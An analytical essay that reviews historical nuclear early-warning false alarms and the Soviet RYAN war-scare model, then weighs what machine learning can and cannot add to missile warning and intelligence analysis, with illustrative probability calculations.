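The best-known story about the 9 November alarm may actually describe the alarm of June 1980. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then a second call reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from ringing the president when a third call told him it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November, but that alarm is usually placed in mid-morning. The June 1980 alarm is a closer match, since it began at about 2:25 a.m. and at one point showed 2,020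 missiles. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports another call, at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, about the rocket body. It went to Brzezinski's military assistant, who wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

### A failed chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

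*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the events of 3 June 1980. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Twelve minutes into the incident the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

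Officers told Senate investigators that they recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern an attack would produce, and the data differed between command posts.

Even so, the alert took 33 minutes to end. The Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference after everyone had stopped believing the data. Hart and Goldwater explain this as a way to close the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But the conference triggered its own procedures, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off. Podvig finds the senators' explanation far too generous, since NORAD had apparently told the others more than once that it saw no attack. He suggests that the checklists didn't cover what to do when operators distrusted the machine.

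On 6 June engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack warning recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report. It also added a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts, which it previously had no way of knowing.

The chip diagnosis was never completely certain. The defense secretary told President Carter that the suspect chip had not failed again when tested. A chip that inserts 2s also does not explain why one screen showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May. In 1985 GAO reported that NORAD had addressed the known causes but that false events "have not stopped".

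### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker south of Moscow that had to check such reports.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the probable cause from the satellite's orbit. Soviet designers had made their satellites look across the edge of the Earth at a shallow angle, partly so that the atmosphere would absorb reflected sunlight. That night the satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun were in line. High clouds, above most of the air that would have absorbed the light, probably reflected sunlight toward the satellite. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) mentions a later official explanation that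 the software could not handle reflections.

Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would start a war with a massive strike, not with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. He had reason to, since only seven of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, had worked for more than 100 days. According to Physics Today, ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. Petrov said in later interviews that he was sure the alarm was false only after about 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

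Petrov's argument that five missiles were too few for a real American attack was a good one, but it relied on a belief about American strategy. A small strike meant to kill the Soviet leadership could have looked much the same. If more clouds had reflected the sun, the system would have counted more missiles, and by the same reasoning the attack would have seemed more likely to be real.

Several command centres above Petrov's would have examined the alarm, and Soviet plans at the time relied mainly on retaliating after warheads had landed, so saying that he prevented a nuclear war is probably an exaggeration. Podvig describes the role of early warning in Soviet nuclear operations as rather limited. Petrov still had to judge the alarm without knowing what his superiors would do. The following year the Soviet Union began keeping a satellite in a different orbit to view the American missile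 fields from a second angle.

### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from Norway's Arctic coast to study the northern lights. A Russian radar detected it correctly. Its operators saw a multi-stage rocket rising from roughly where an American submarine might fire. Even a single missile could have been the start of an attack, meant to blind the radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion.

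Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The doubt lasted several minutes, usually put at fewer than ten, until tracking showed the rocket heading away from Russia. Accounts differ on whether anyone in Moscow seriously considered firing, and Yeltsin had political reasons to dramatize the episode.

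### RYAN, a computer model of the danger of war

The Soviet RYAN programme, unlike the systems behind these alarms, was meant to give strategic warning. Its name is a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". American documents often call the programme VRYAN, with an extra letter for "surprise".

RYAN included a computer model that the KGB developed in the 1970s. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a formerly secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes the model using intelligence reports. The model held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly based on what Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The model calculated Soviet power as a percentage of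 American power.

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's actual result by 1984 |
| 40 | The danger line, below which the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

According to one report, the Soviet Union would attack first within weeks if its score fell below 40. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, had based any plans on the score, and it could not tell how far the model influenced the leaders. It suspected that a number from a computer appealed to them, since almost all had trained as engineers.

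The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became strong enough, so they treated a measure of relative strength as a measure of danger. The arithmetic may have been sound, but a bad year for the Soviet economy could presumably move the score closer to a warning of war even if the United States had done nothing.

The other part of RYAN relied on people. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. Watching for a nuclear strike became the service's "main objective", according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). KGB stations abroad received lists of signs to look for. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior officer in the London station who was secretly working for Britain, later published some of the instructions. Officers were to count the lit windows and parked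 cars at government buildings at night, and to watch for changes in the price paid to blood donors, although donors in Britain are not paid.

Stations that were told to look for signs of war would reliably find some. If a station watches 20 signs, and each independently has a one in ten chance of looking suspicious in an ordinary fortnight, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will. If the station passes on only the suspicious ones, Moscow gets what looks like new evidence of war in almost every report. Reports from several capitals would seem to confirm each other, even though the stations were all working from similar questions.

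Gordievsky said that officers who did not expect an attack sent alarming reports anyway because Moscow wanted them, and that Moscow then became more alarmed and asked for more. The Board's review gives this some support, as it found that many of the KGB's specialists on the United States had serious reservations about Andropov's views, yet the service went along. American agencies may have accidentally made matters worse. The FBI noted that some material these agencies passed to the Soviets through double agents could be read as a sign of plans for a first strike.

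### How serious was the scare of 1983?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union had used exercises to hide its own preparations for invading Czechoslovakia, and it responded by putting air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that fighter-bombers in East Germany were kept loaded with nuclear bombs around the clock.

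American intelligence judged twice in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war and that their talk of such a danger was propaganda. The Board called this judgment far too confident and thought that at least some of the leaders were truly afraid. A CIA study (1997) also leaned toward the view that the fear was genuine. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, finds both fear and bluster in the documents. Others, including the historian Simon Miles, think that later writers have greatly exaggerated the danger from Able Archer.

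The loaded aircraft are harder to dismiss than the speeches, but a military can take precautions without its leaders expecting an attack. Nor does an order to look for signs of war prove that those who gave it expected one. The evidence of real anxiety in the KGB and parts of the military seems fairly strong, but the evidence that the world came close to war that November is much weaker.

The Board mainly criticized the analysts' method. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation, estimate its probability, and ask what would happen if they wrongly rejected it. Dismissing a real Soviet fear could have led NATO to hold provocative exercises when they were most dangerous. The officers running Able Archer did nothing in response to the Soviet alert, and the Board thought they had made the right decision on instinct.

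### What machine learning would have changed

Machine learning might well have prevented the false alarm of September 1983, but only if it had been trained on the right examples. By 2000, as Forden and colleagues note, Russia had more than 15 years of records of natural effects that could look like missiles in its satellite data. A classifier could learn from those records. In 1983 the system was new, and its designers probably had no training data that included the alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that caused the alarm.

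Software that had learned the normal pattern of messages could also have caught the faulty chip, because the missile counts it produced changed at random. But NORAD fixed the problem with ordinary error checks, so the failure is a weak argument for machine learning.

The simulated attack of 1979 would be harder for a classifier to identify as false. Nobody has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so a classifier has to learn what one looks like from test launches and simulations. A realistic exercise scenario would match that training data very closely and could get a higher confidence score than a real attack. Officers recognised the false attack because they could check the satellites and radars separately, and a better classifier working from the same corrupted feed would not have helped them.

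A learning system would not have helped in 1995 either, because the radar detected the rocket correctly and the crew had not received the letter announcing the launch. It would probably also repeat RYAN's error. It could work out its own weights for the 40,000 items, but it would need past cases to learn from, and the record contains no nuclear first strikes. Someone would have to choose a substitute, as the KGB chose the Second World War. The reports of lit windows would still be entered as data like everything else.

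A modern system could also be worse, because its errors could be harder to recognize. In June 1980, the screens showed obvious nonsense, and officers could telephone NORAD to ask about it. Podvig asks what would have happened if the screens had shown a sophisticated AI program's assessment and NORAD had not known how the program reached it.

Enemy deception caused none of these false alarms, so they offer only limited evidence about it. Accidental faults rarely produce matching signals, whereas a competent deceiver would try to produce them. In 1980 the command posts saw different numbers, and in 1983 the radars detected nothing. Hart and Goldwater asked, but did not answer, whether the controllers who had dealt well enough with stray data on a quiet night could have handled a real attack that began with stray data in the system.

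## What can machine learning add to missile warning?

Space Force crews track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, of which about 1,200 are false for every real one (Sodders, 2023, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an official article about a project to reduce false events). These figures imply about five real launches a month. The rest are false tracks, which are series of detections that a computer has wrongly joined into a possible flight path. An operator has to dismiss each one, but very few lead to anything like the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

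Machine learning has the best prospects in this routine sorting, which happens long before anyone calls a conference. The benefit varies a lot from task to task.

### Finding a faint hot spot

A distant missile may fill only a few pixels of a satellite's infrared image, with no shape or texture to identify it. The simplest fixed rule for detecting one compares each pixel with its surroundings and flags any that is brighter by more than a set amount.

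Suppose an image has a million pixels of random noise, and the missile's pixel is on average 4.5 standard deviations brighter than the background (the standard deviation measures how much the noise typically varies). A threshold of five standard deviations produces about one false detection in every three or four images, but detects the missile only 31 per cent of the time. Lowering the threshold to four raises that to 69 per cent but produces about 32 false detections per image.

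Cleverer methods that need no training examples use more of the picture. One large family splits a sequence of images into three parts:

image = background + targets + noise

The background is repetitive, so a few patterns can describe most of it, while the targets occupy very few pixels. The algorithm looks for the split between background and targets that best fits both descriptions. It can still make errors where the background has small, sharp features, such as the bright edge of a cloud.

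A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal weights, so it can pick up differences between targets and clutter that nobody has written into a rule. Most researchers now take this approach. In *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection*, Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues (2026) review 1,035 papers, more than half of them on deep neural networks. They conclude that no algorithm yet copes with all the main difficulties at once. The field also lacks a single large, realistic set of test images, and its usual scores do not account for how hard the images were, so a very high score may only mean that the targets were easy to see.

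Some of the more informative measurements come from wildfire detection, which is a similar problem. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of networks for nine commercial satellites, in whose images a young fire often fills one pixel or less. Only about 0.011 per cent of the usable pixels in the test images showed fire, so a program that never reported a fire would have classified about 99.99 per cent of them correctly. The researchers therefore used average precision instead of accuracy. Average precision is higher when a program finds more of the fire pixels and mistakenly reports fewer others. A perfect program scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.0001.

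Rötzer and colleagues' best network, which was first trained to fill in hidden patches of unlabelled images, scored 0.699. An ordinary network trained only on labelled images scored up to 0.650. A faster version of the new network scored slightly lower, at 0.640, although they describe both versions as better than the ordinary network.

When judged on whole fires rather than pixels, the best network scored 0.744 on a measure that balances missed fires against false reports. If the two errors were equally common, it would have missed about a quarter of the fires, and about a quarter of its reports would have been false. Every scene in the data contained at least one real fire, so the share of false reports would probably be higher in ordinary use.

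These results do not transfer directly to missiles. A large rocket engine is much brighter than a small fire, and a warning satellite can watch it for minutes. The scores above also compare one network with another, so they do not show how much machine learning improves on fixed rules.

### Telling a missile from a fire or the sun

The first generation of American warning satellites, which the Space Force retired in September 2026, also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions, according to Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. Fixed rules can filter out many such sources. One rule might reject anything that stays still, and another any bright spot where the angles between sun, cloud and satellite would produce a reflection. These rules are easy to check, but engineers have to anticipate each case, which the Soviet designers failed to do before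 1983, and retune the rules for each new sensor.

A learned classifier can weigh many weak clues together. A source that is a little too slow, a little too steady and rather close to the angle for a reflection might pass each rule on its own but still be very unlikely to be a missile.

Another method is to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with records of known missiles. Agahi (2026) suggests in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that this could help show whether a warning is credible. A good match would suggest a particular type of rocket, but it would be less useful for distinguishing an attack from a space launch, because some space rockets are converted missiles. The launch site and flight path are better clues, as is advance notice of a launch, which the Russian radar crew lacked in 1995.

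Developers must also correct the classifier's confidence score for how rare missiles are. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of real and false tracks and gives a new track a score of 0.98, or odds of 49 to 1. In the Space Force's actual traffic, false tracks outnumber real ones 1,200 to 1. The odds that this track is real are then 49 to 1,200, a probability of about 4 per cent. Developers can build in the correction if they know the proportion of real tracks, but that proportion could change quickly in a war.

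### Joining detections into tracks

Tracking software normally predicts where an object will appear next and looks for a detection near that spot, which removes most random noise. Suppose the software in the example above, with the lower threshold, requires detections in three out of five successive images and counts any detection within a patch of about a hundred pixels. The missile passes this test more than 80 per cent of the time, while noise starts a false track only about once in 500 images.

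Real clutter, such as the bright edge of a cloud, can persist from one image to the next and may drift like a slow object, so it can pass a test that random noise would fail. A classifier that examines the whole track has more information than one that examines a single image.

Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, has been developing software of this kind, called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. It uses dozens of features of each track, including speed and altitude. Sodders reports a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks in which the method could have removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real ones.

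That would save a lot of work, although about 240 false tracks would remain for each real one. The claim that no real track was lost is harder to judge. If the study had the same mix of tracks as everyday traffic, it contained only about 83 real ones. Losing none of 83 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 3.5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The study may well have included more real tracks, which would make the result stronger.

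The software could either hide tracks it classifies as false or show them to operators with a label. Hiding them would save operators more time, but they would have no chance to notice a real missile that the software had rejected by mistake. Sodders describes the aim as showing operators fewer false events, but a Northrop manager told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would still present a doubtful track to a person, who would decide.

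Manoeuvring objects are difficult for any tracker to follow. Hypersonic gliders fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can turn, so a prediction from their earlier path may be wrong. A model could learn typical turns from past flights, but there are few flights to learn from. More satellites would probably help more than such a model. Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* quotes the officer running the American ground software, who expects satellites in lower orbits to follow such weapons after the engine burn, when present coverage is patchy.

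### Several objects in one blur

Two objects close together can appear as a single blurred spot. Bouwmans and colleagues distinguish this problem from ordinary detection because the software must work out how many objects are in the spot and locate each to within a fraction of a pixel. Different combinations can produce nearly the same blur. For example, two equally bright objects may look much like a bright one beside a dim one.

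Conventional methods use what engineers know about the sensor to look for a small number of point sources that would reproduce the spot. A neural network can learn the same task from simulated spots whose contents are known. It may be faster and cope better with noise, but it will also tend to find the arrangements that were common in the simulations. If most of the simulated spots contained one warhead and two decoys, the network may count three objects where there are two.

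The count can affect the decision, since Petrov partly relied on five missiles being too few for a real attack.

### Noticing a faulty sensor

A program can also learn a sensor's normal readings and report any departure from them. Agahi points out that this could help operators recognise a warning caused by faulty equipment. While a fixed check catches a reading outside its permitted range, a learned model might also catch two readings that are each within range but do not normally occur together.

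Spotting faults may be the task for which machine learning has the best data. A model can learn it from long records of ordinary operation, which warning networks have plenty of, and needs no examples of missiles. But a real attack would not resemble those records either, so a program that treats unusual data as a sign of a fault could misclassify hundreds of genuine missiles as errors. It would be safer to use the program only to check the sensor's own condition, such as its temperature and power supply, and not to assess missile reports.

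### What is in service and what is only planned

Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that Northrop intended to deliver its software for reducing false tracks in early 2025 and that operational use would start that year. Neither the company nor the Space Force appears to have announced that use has begun, so the software's current status is unclear.

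A different learned system is probably in use. On 23 September 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted new processing software for Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), the ground system that will handle data from both old and new warning satellites. SciTec (2025), which developed the software, said it included "AI/ML throughout the stack" and made the system much more sensitive. Space Operations Command and Space Systems Command, the parts of the Space Force that use and buy the software, announced better accuracy and faster detection but did not mention AI. None of the three organizations published measurements of these improvements.

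SciTec's October 2025 statement is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's view a month earlier that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Part of the explanation may be that the 11th squadron's centre handles regional military events, while the 2nd Space Warning Squadron has the "no-fail" national warning mission. In 2025 the Space Force planned for FORGE to support that mission by early 2027. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Space Force also planned to add features to the software every year, so a test of one version may be a poor guide to how the next performs.

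The Pentagon's most ambitious project is still only a request to industry. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" by 24 September. The software would combine live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, geographical data and classified intelligence reports, then issue alerts with confidence scores. The Pentagon wants results displayed within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two.

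Five seconds is useful for missile defence, where someone has to choose which incoming object to shoot at. It would be much less useful to a president deciding whether to retaliate, because most of the delay in that decision comes from waiting for the radar and talking to people. The request also leaves the human role open, allowing for an analyst in the process, a person supervising it, or "automated workflows".

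The satellites that would supply data to these systems are also late or uncertain. Albon reports that the Space Force retired its last two older satellites before it started fielding the new generation. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) says the agency developing missile-warning satellites for low orbit should be more realistic about the risks to delivery. New sensors would also produce somewhat different data, so a classifier trained on data from the old ones would probably need retraining.

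Much less is public about other countries. Bouwmans and colleagues estimate that Chinese laboratories produce at least 70 per cent of the published work on small infrared targets, and the most active author works at China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution. This is good evidence of research capacity and fits the interest in sensor fusion that Richter and Tom found in Chinese journals, but it does not show that China's warning centres use any of these methods. Publication counts could also understate American research, since American companies working on secret systems have little reason to publish.

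Russia has replaced its Soviet-era warning satellites with a newer series, but very little is publicly known about the software that processes their data. No public source clearly shows that Russia uses a learned classifier for missile warning. Because Russia is so secretive about such systems, this is only weak evidence that it doesn't use one.

### There are no attacks to learn from

Test launches provide real examples of missiles in flight, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran have added examples of missiles fired in combat. But no sensor has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, because the only nuclear attacks were two bombs dropped from aircraft in 1945.

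A classifier needs examples of every category. Developers have enough examples of "missile" and "not a missile" to make a useful start, though they have to keep adding new weapons to the training data, as Northrop's manager told C4ISRNET. But a classifier that separates "nuclear attack" from "not a nuclear attack" would have no examples of the first category. Developers can simulate attacks, but the model then learns the simulation's assumptions about how an enemy would attack. It might give a low score to a different kind of attack, perhaps a few missiles aimed at satellites and command posts.

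The alternative is to train a model only on data from ordinary days and have it flag anything unusual. It could do this well, flagging a salvo from several submarines, but it would also flag a large exercise, a new type of space rocket or a strange reflection. It has no examples from which to learn which unusual events are hostile.

A leader needs to know roughly where a tracked missile will land, which can be calculated with ordinary physics and no machine learning, but also why someone launched it. A missile gives off the same heat in a test as in a war, and one heading for a city could be the start of an attack, an unauthorised launch or a test that has gone wrong. Agahi similarly argues that judging whether a launch is a real threat takes political and military context that an AI system may lack. Intelligence reports would supply some of that context, but the system would still have no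 past nuclear attacks from which to learn how much weight to give each report.

### How much should one alarm count?

Even an excellent detector can produce alarms that are nearly always false if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 10 million. A warning system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm per 100,000 days, or about one every 274 years.

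An alarm is then 0.999/0.00001, or 99,900, times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one. By Bayes' theorem:

odds after the alarm = odds before × 99,900 = 0.0000001 × 99,900 ≈ 0.01

So the probability of an attack given the alarm is only about 1 per cent. A second alarm from a fully independent sensor of the same quality multiplies the odds by 99,900 again, to about 1,000 to 1, or a probability of 99.9 per cent.

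If both sensors share the flaw that caused the first alarm, or if one deceiver can feed false data to both, the second alarm leaves the probability at 1 per cent. If the overlap is partial, and just one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms also sets off the second, two alarms raise the probability to only about 50 per cent.

| Situation (illustrative) | Chance that an attack is under way |
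|---|---|
| Ordinary day, one alarm | 1% |
| Ordinary day, one alarm, after cutting false alarms by 80% | 5% |
| Ordinary day, two independent alarms | 99.9% |
| Ordinary day, two alarms, 1 in 100 false alarms shared | 50% |
| Ordinary day, two alarms, all false alarms shared | 1% |
| Crisis (prior chance 1 in 1,000), one alarm | 99% |
| The same crisis, with false alarms 100 times as common | 50% |

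The second row roughly shows what better software could achieve. An 80 per cent cut in false alarms, with no loss of detection, raises the answer from 1 to 5 per cent. (Northrop's 80 per cent is for false tracks, not false alarms, so it would not carry over directly.) A second independent sensor raises it to 99.9 per cent. Machine learning that improves one sensor therefore helps, but it would do more harm than good if it made two sensors less independent. That could happen if both classifiers learned from the same simulated attacks, or if one program combined the satellite and radar data before anyone had looked at them separately. FORGE is meant to take in data from ground radars eventually.

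The assumed false-alarm rate is also very generous. Four incidents led to threat assessment conferences in the eighteen months that Hart and Goldwater examined, or about one every 137 days. At that rate, and with the same daily chance of attack, the probability that a given conference was responding to a real attack would be about 1 in 73,000.

The daily chance of attack is a guess as well. If the chance of a nuclear attack were 1 per cent a year, spread evenly over the days, the daily chance would be about 275 times higher than in the example, and the probability that a single alarm meant a real attack would be about 73 per cent. I would not put much weight on any of these exact figures, since nobody can measure the underlying chance of attack.

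The prior probability of an attack matters even more in a crisis. If it is assumed to be 1 in 1,000, one alarm raises it to 99 per cent, but if the true prior is 1 in 100,000, the same alarm raises it to only about 50 per cent. A crisis is also likely to bring more exercises, missile movements and jamming, which could raise the false-alarm rate.

The proposed Synthesis Engine would mix these quantities because it would draw on both intelligence reports and sensors. A score of 99 per cent might come mostly from the sensors, or from one alarm and a set of worrying reports. An officer who did not know which could easily raise the estimate further because the political situation looked bad, counting the same reports twice.

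## How much faster can machine learning make intelligence analysis?

The intelligence reports that would feed such a system start as photographs, intercepts and documents, and agencies collect far more than their staff can examine. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite imagery for the US government. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), then NGA's director, said its archive in Amazon's cloud held more than 290 petabytes, or 290 million gigabytes, and that the agency had supplied more than 325 million unclassified images across the government in 2024. In *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, his successor, Bredenkamp (2026), told Congress that the volume of incoming data would more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

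NGA does not say how much of this people look at, but an experiment at the University of Missouri gives some idea of how fast they can work. Students took about 60 hours each to search roughly 90,000 square kilometres of China for one type of missile site. At that pace, one person would need about 50 working years to search all the land on Earth once.

### Missile sites in south-east China

In an experiment published in 2017, the Missouri researchers tested how much a neural network could speed up a search for surface-to-air missile sites, which defend against aircraft. These sites don't move, and most have four to six launch pads in a ring or semicircle, so they are much easier to find than mobile nuclear missiles.

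The researchers had only 94 sites to train the network on, all in China but outside the search area, so they started with one already trained to recognise everyday objects in 1.2 million photographs. They also made 9,504 versions of each site's picture by turning, flipping and shifting it. As examples of places without a missile site, they used pictures of similar landscape five kilometres north, south, east and west of each site.

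The network then scanned about 19.7 million overlapping image tiles of the coast opposite Taiwan and flagged about 93,000 of them. Another program grouped neighbouring flags, threw out isolated ones and ranked the remaining 2,100 or so candidates. People looked at these one at a time and pressed a key to accept or reject each.

| Searchers | Help from the network | Time per person | Score balancing missed sites against false reports |
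|---|---|---|---|
| Three students with 500 to 900 hours of experience | None | 60 hours on average | 90.0% |
| Four novices | Yes | 42 minutes on average | 89.9% |
| Two people with at least 1,000 hours of experience | Yes | An hour or less | 96.8% |

After a small correction for differences in the area covered, the novices were 81 times faster than the unaided students and about as accurate.

The area held only 16 real sites, so more than 99 per cent of the network's candidates were wrong. The four novices spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each candidate and, judging by their scores, accepted only three false ones in total. They could reject the rest so quickly because missile sites have a distinctive layout.

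The 81-fold figure includes only the searchers' time. Training the final network took 15 hours of computing, scanning took longer, and people had already spent time finding and labelling the examples.

A more serious problem is that all six people who used the network missed the same site. The network had detected it with 99.999 per cent confidence, but the grouping program discarded the detection because no neighbouring tile had a flag, so nobody was shown the site. The software also skipped about 5 per cent of the images, mostly of countryside, because they were not sharp enough, though these happened to contain no sites. People who share a filter will all miss whatever it removes, so they cannot correct each other's omissions in the way that people searching separately can.

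A later network did much better on the same stretch of coast. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) cut the 2,100 candidates to 354 and kept all 16 real sites in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*. They then trained other networks to look for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles at each candidate. Combining the results removed more than 85 per cent of the remaining errors without losing a site, which would leave at most about 50 false candidates.

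### Why agencies report smaller gains

The best-known American system for this work is Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that uses computer vision to find objects in imagery. According to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, Maven helped analysts sort through 40 per cent more imagery in a year, which is useful but far less than 81 times.

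Both figures could be right, because analysts do much more than search. Suppose searching takes up 30 per cent of their time and a machine makes it 81 times faster. The other 70 per cent takes as long as before, so they get through only about 42 per cent more work. If incoming data triples in six years, it grows by about 20 per cent a year, which would cancel a gain of that size in two years.

Whitworth also said that an Army team of 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell of more than 2,000 people used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A lot besides machine learning has changed since 2003, though, and choosing targets is a different job from judging whether another state is preparing for war.

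Whitworth did not say how many of Maven's detections were wrong. The best public figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, the data show that human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Current versions may well be more accurate.

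### Russian satellites before the invasion of Ukraine

Models have few past preparations for war to learn from, so one alternative is to flag departures from normal activity, as in missile warning. Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025) tried this in *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, using public data on the orbits of 2,544 Russian objects around the time of the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

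They trained a separate autoencoder for each object. An autoencoder is a model that compresses its input and then rebuilds an approximation of it. These compressed the six numbers that describe an orbit into five. A model trained on normal data should rebuild normal orbits well, so a large error suggests that something has changed. The training data ran from August 2017 to August 2021.

| Period | Relation to the training data | Observations flagged as unusual |
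|---|---|---|
| February to August 2021 | Inside it | 0.19% |
| August 2021 to February 2022, just before the invasion | Begins the day after it ends | 3.01% |
| February 2022 to February 2024, after the invasion | Six months to two and a half years later | 27.83% |

The middle column suggests that flags rose sixteenfold before the invasion simply because the model was no longer working on its training data. Models usually do best on the data they trained on, and the comparison period was part of that data. The largest early jump, from 671 flags in August 2021 to 4,297 in September, came just as the training data ran out. Kurtenbach and colleagues instead interpret the rise as evidence of unusual Russian activity that could help warn of future wars.

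The errors would probably have kept growing even without a war, because a model trained on older data becomes less accurate as conditions change. *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (Voutaz, 2025), a Swiss defence office's review, calls this concept drift. For example, satellites in low orbits gradually sink, and they sank faster in these years because the Sun was becoming more active and expanding the upper atmosphere. Most of the 2,544 objects were also probably dead, since Russia had only about 200 working satellites, and a dead satellite cannot be used to prepare for a war.

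Another reason for doubt is that the statistical test treats about 1.7 million observations as independent, although many are repeated sightings of the same object. The study also had no list of real manoeuvres to check the models against, so it scored them on whether they flagged the same points as a simple outlier rule. By that measure, an older and simpler method did almost as well as the autoencoder (0.758 against 0.764).

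Patterns are also easy to find after an event. The study compares six orbital measurements across several types of satellite, and some of them will have changed in any half-year. One group showed a sharp change just before the invasion, but it came mainly from a small educational satellite built by a university in Samara. Kurtenbach and colleagues present this as a demonstration that the method can find objects worth a closer look. It demonstrates at least as well that a harmless change can look like a warning to people who know that a war followed.

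A better test would be to train the models on data up to each of many dates, most of them not followed by a war, and count the flags in the next six months. If the number rises about sixteenfold after every date, the rise in 2021 is not evidence of a link to Ukraine. Until someone runs this test, the study is very weak evidence that satellite orbits can give strategic warning.

### Illicit nuclear trade

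Machine learning has a better record with trade data. A state secretly seeking nuclear weapons often has to buy equipment abroad through front companies, which leave customs and business records. *Signals in the Noise*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the group's two-year pilot project with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, which specialises in tracing illicit networks.

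The project used software to prepare public records and analyse the links between companies. Preparing the records automatically saved analysts hundreds of hours and helped them find twice as many potentially risky companies and other entities as earlier manual work had. Machine learning produced 50 new leads for people to investigate from more than four million records.

The project identified at least ten entities that the US government added to an export control list during the two years. This is much better evidence than a test score because a separate organisation reached the same view, although it may already have known about some of them. The summary omits how many of the 50 leads were innocent and how many smugglers the software missed. Its suggestion that smugglers may one day be unable to evade detection seems far too optimistic.

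Trade monitoring suits machine learning partly because mistakes do little harm. Analysts can spend weeks on a lead before anyone acts on it, and a wrong lead mostly wastes their time.

### Language models for analysts

LLMs have extended this kind of help to text. In a typical search tool, software converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the analyst's question, and finds the closest matches. The LLM then writes an answer based on those documents. Voutaz recommends this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, as one way to reduce errors from generative models, which always return an answer, even if it is a poor one.

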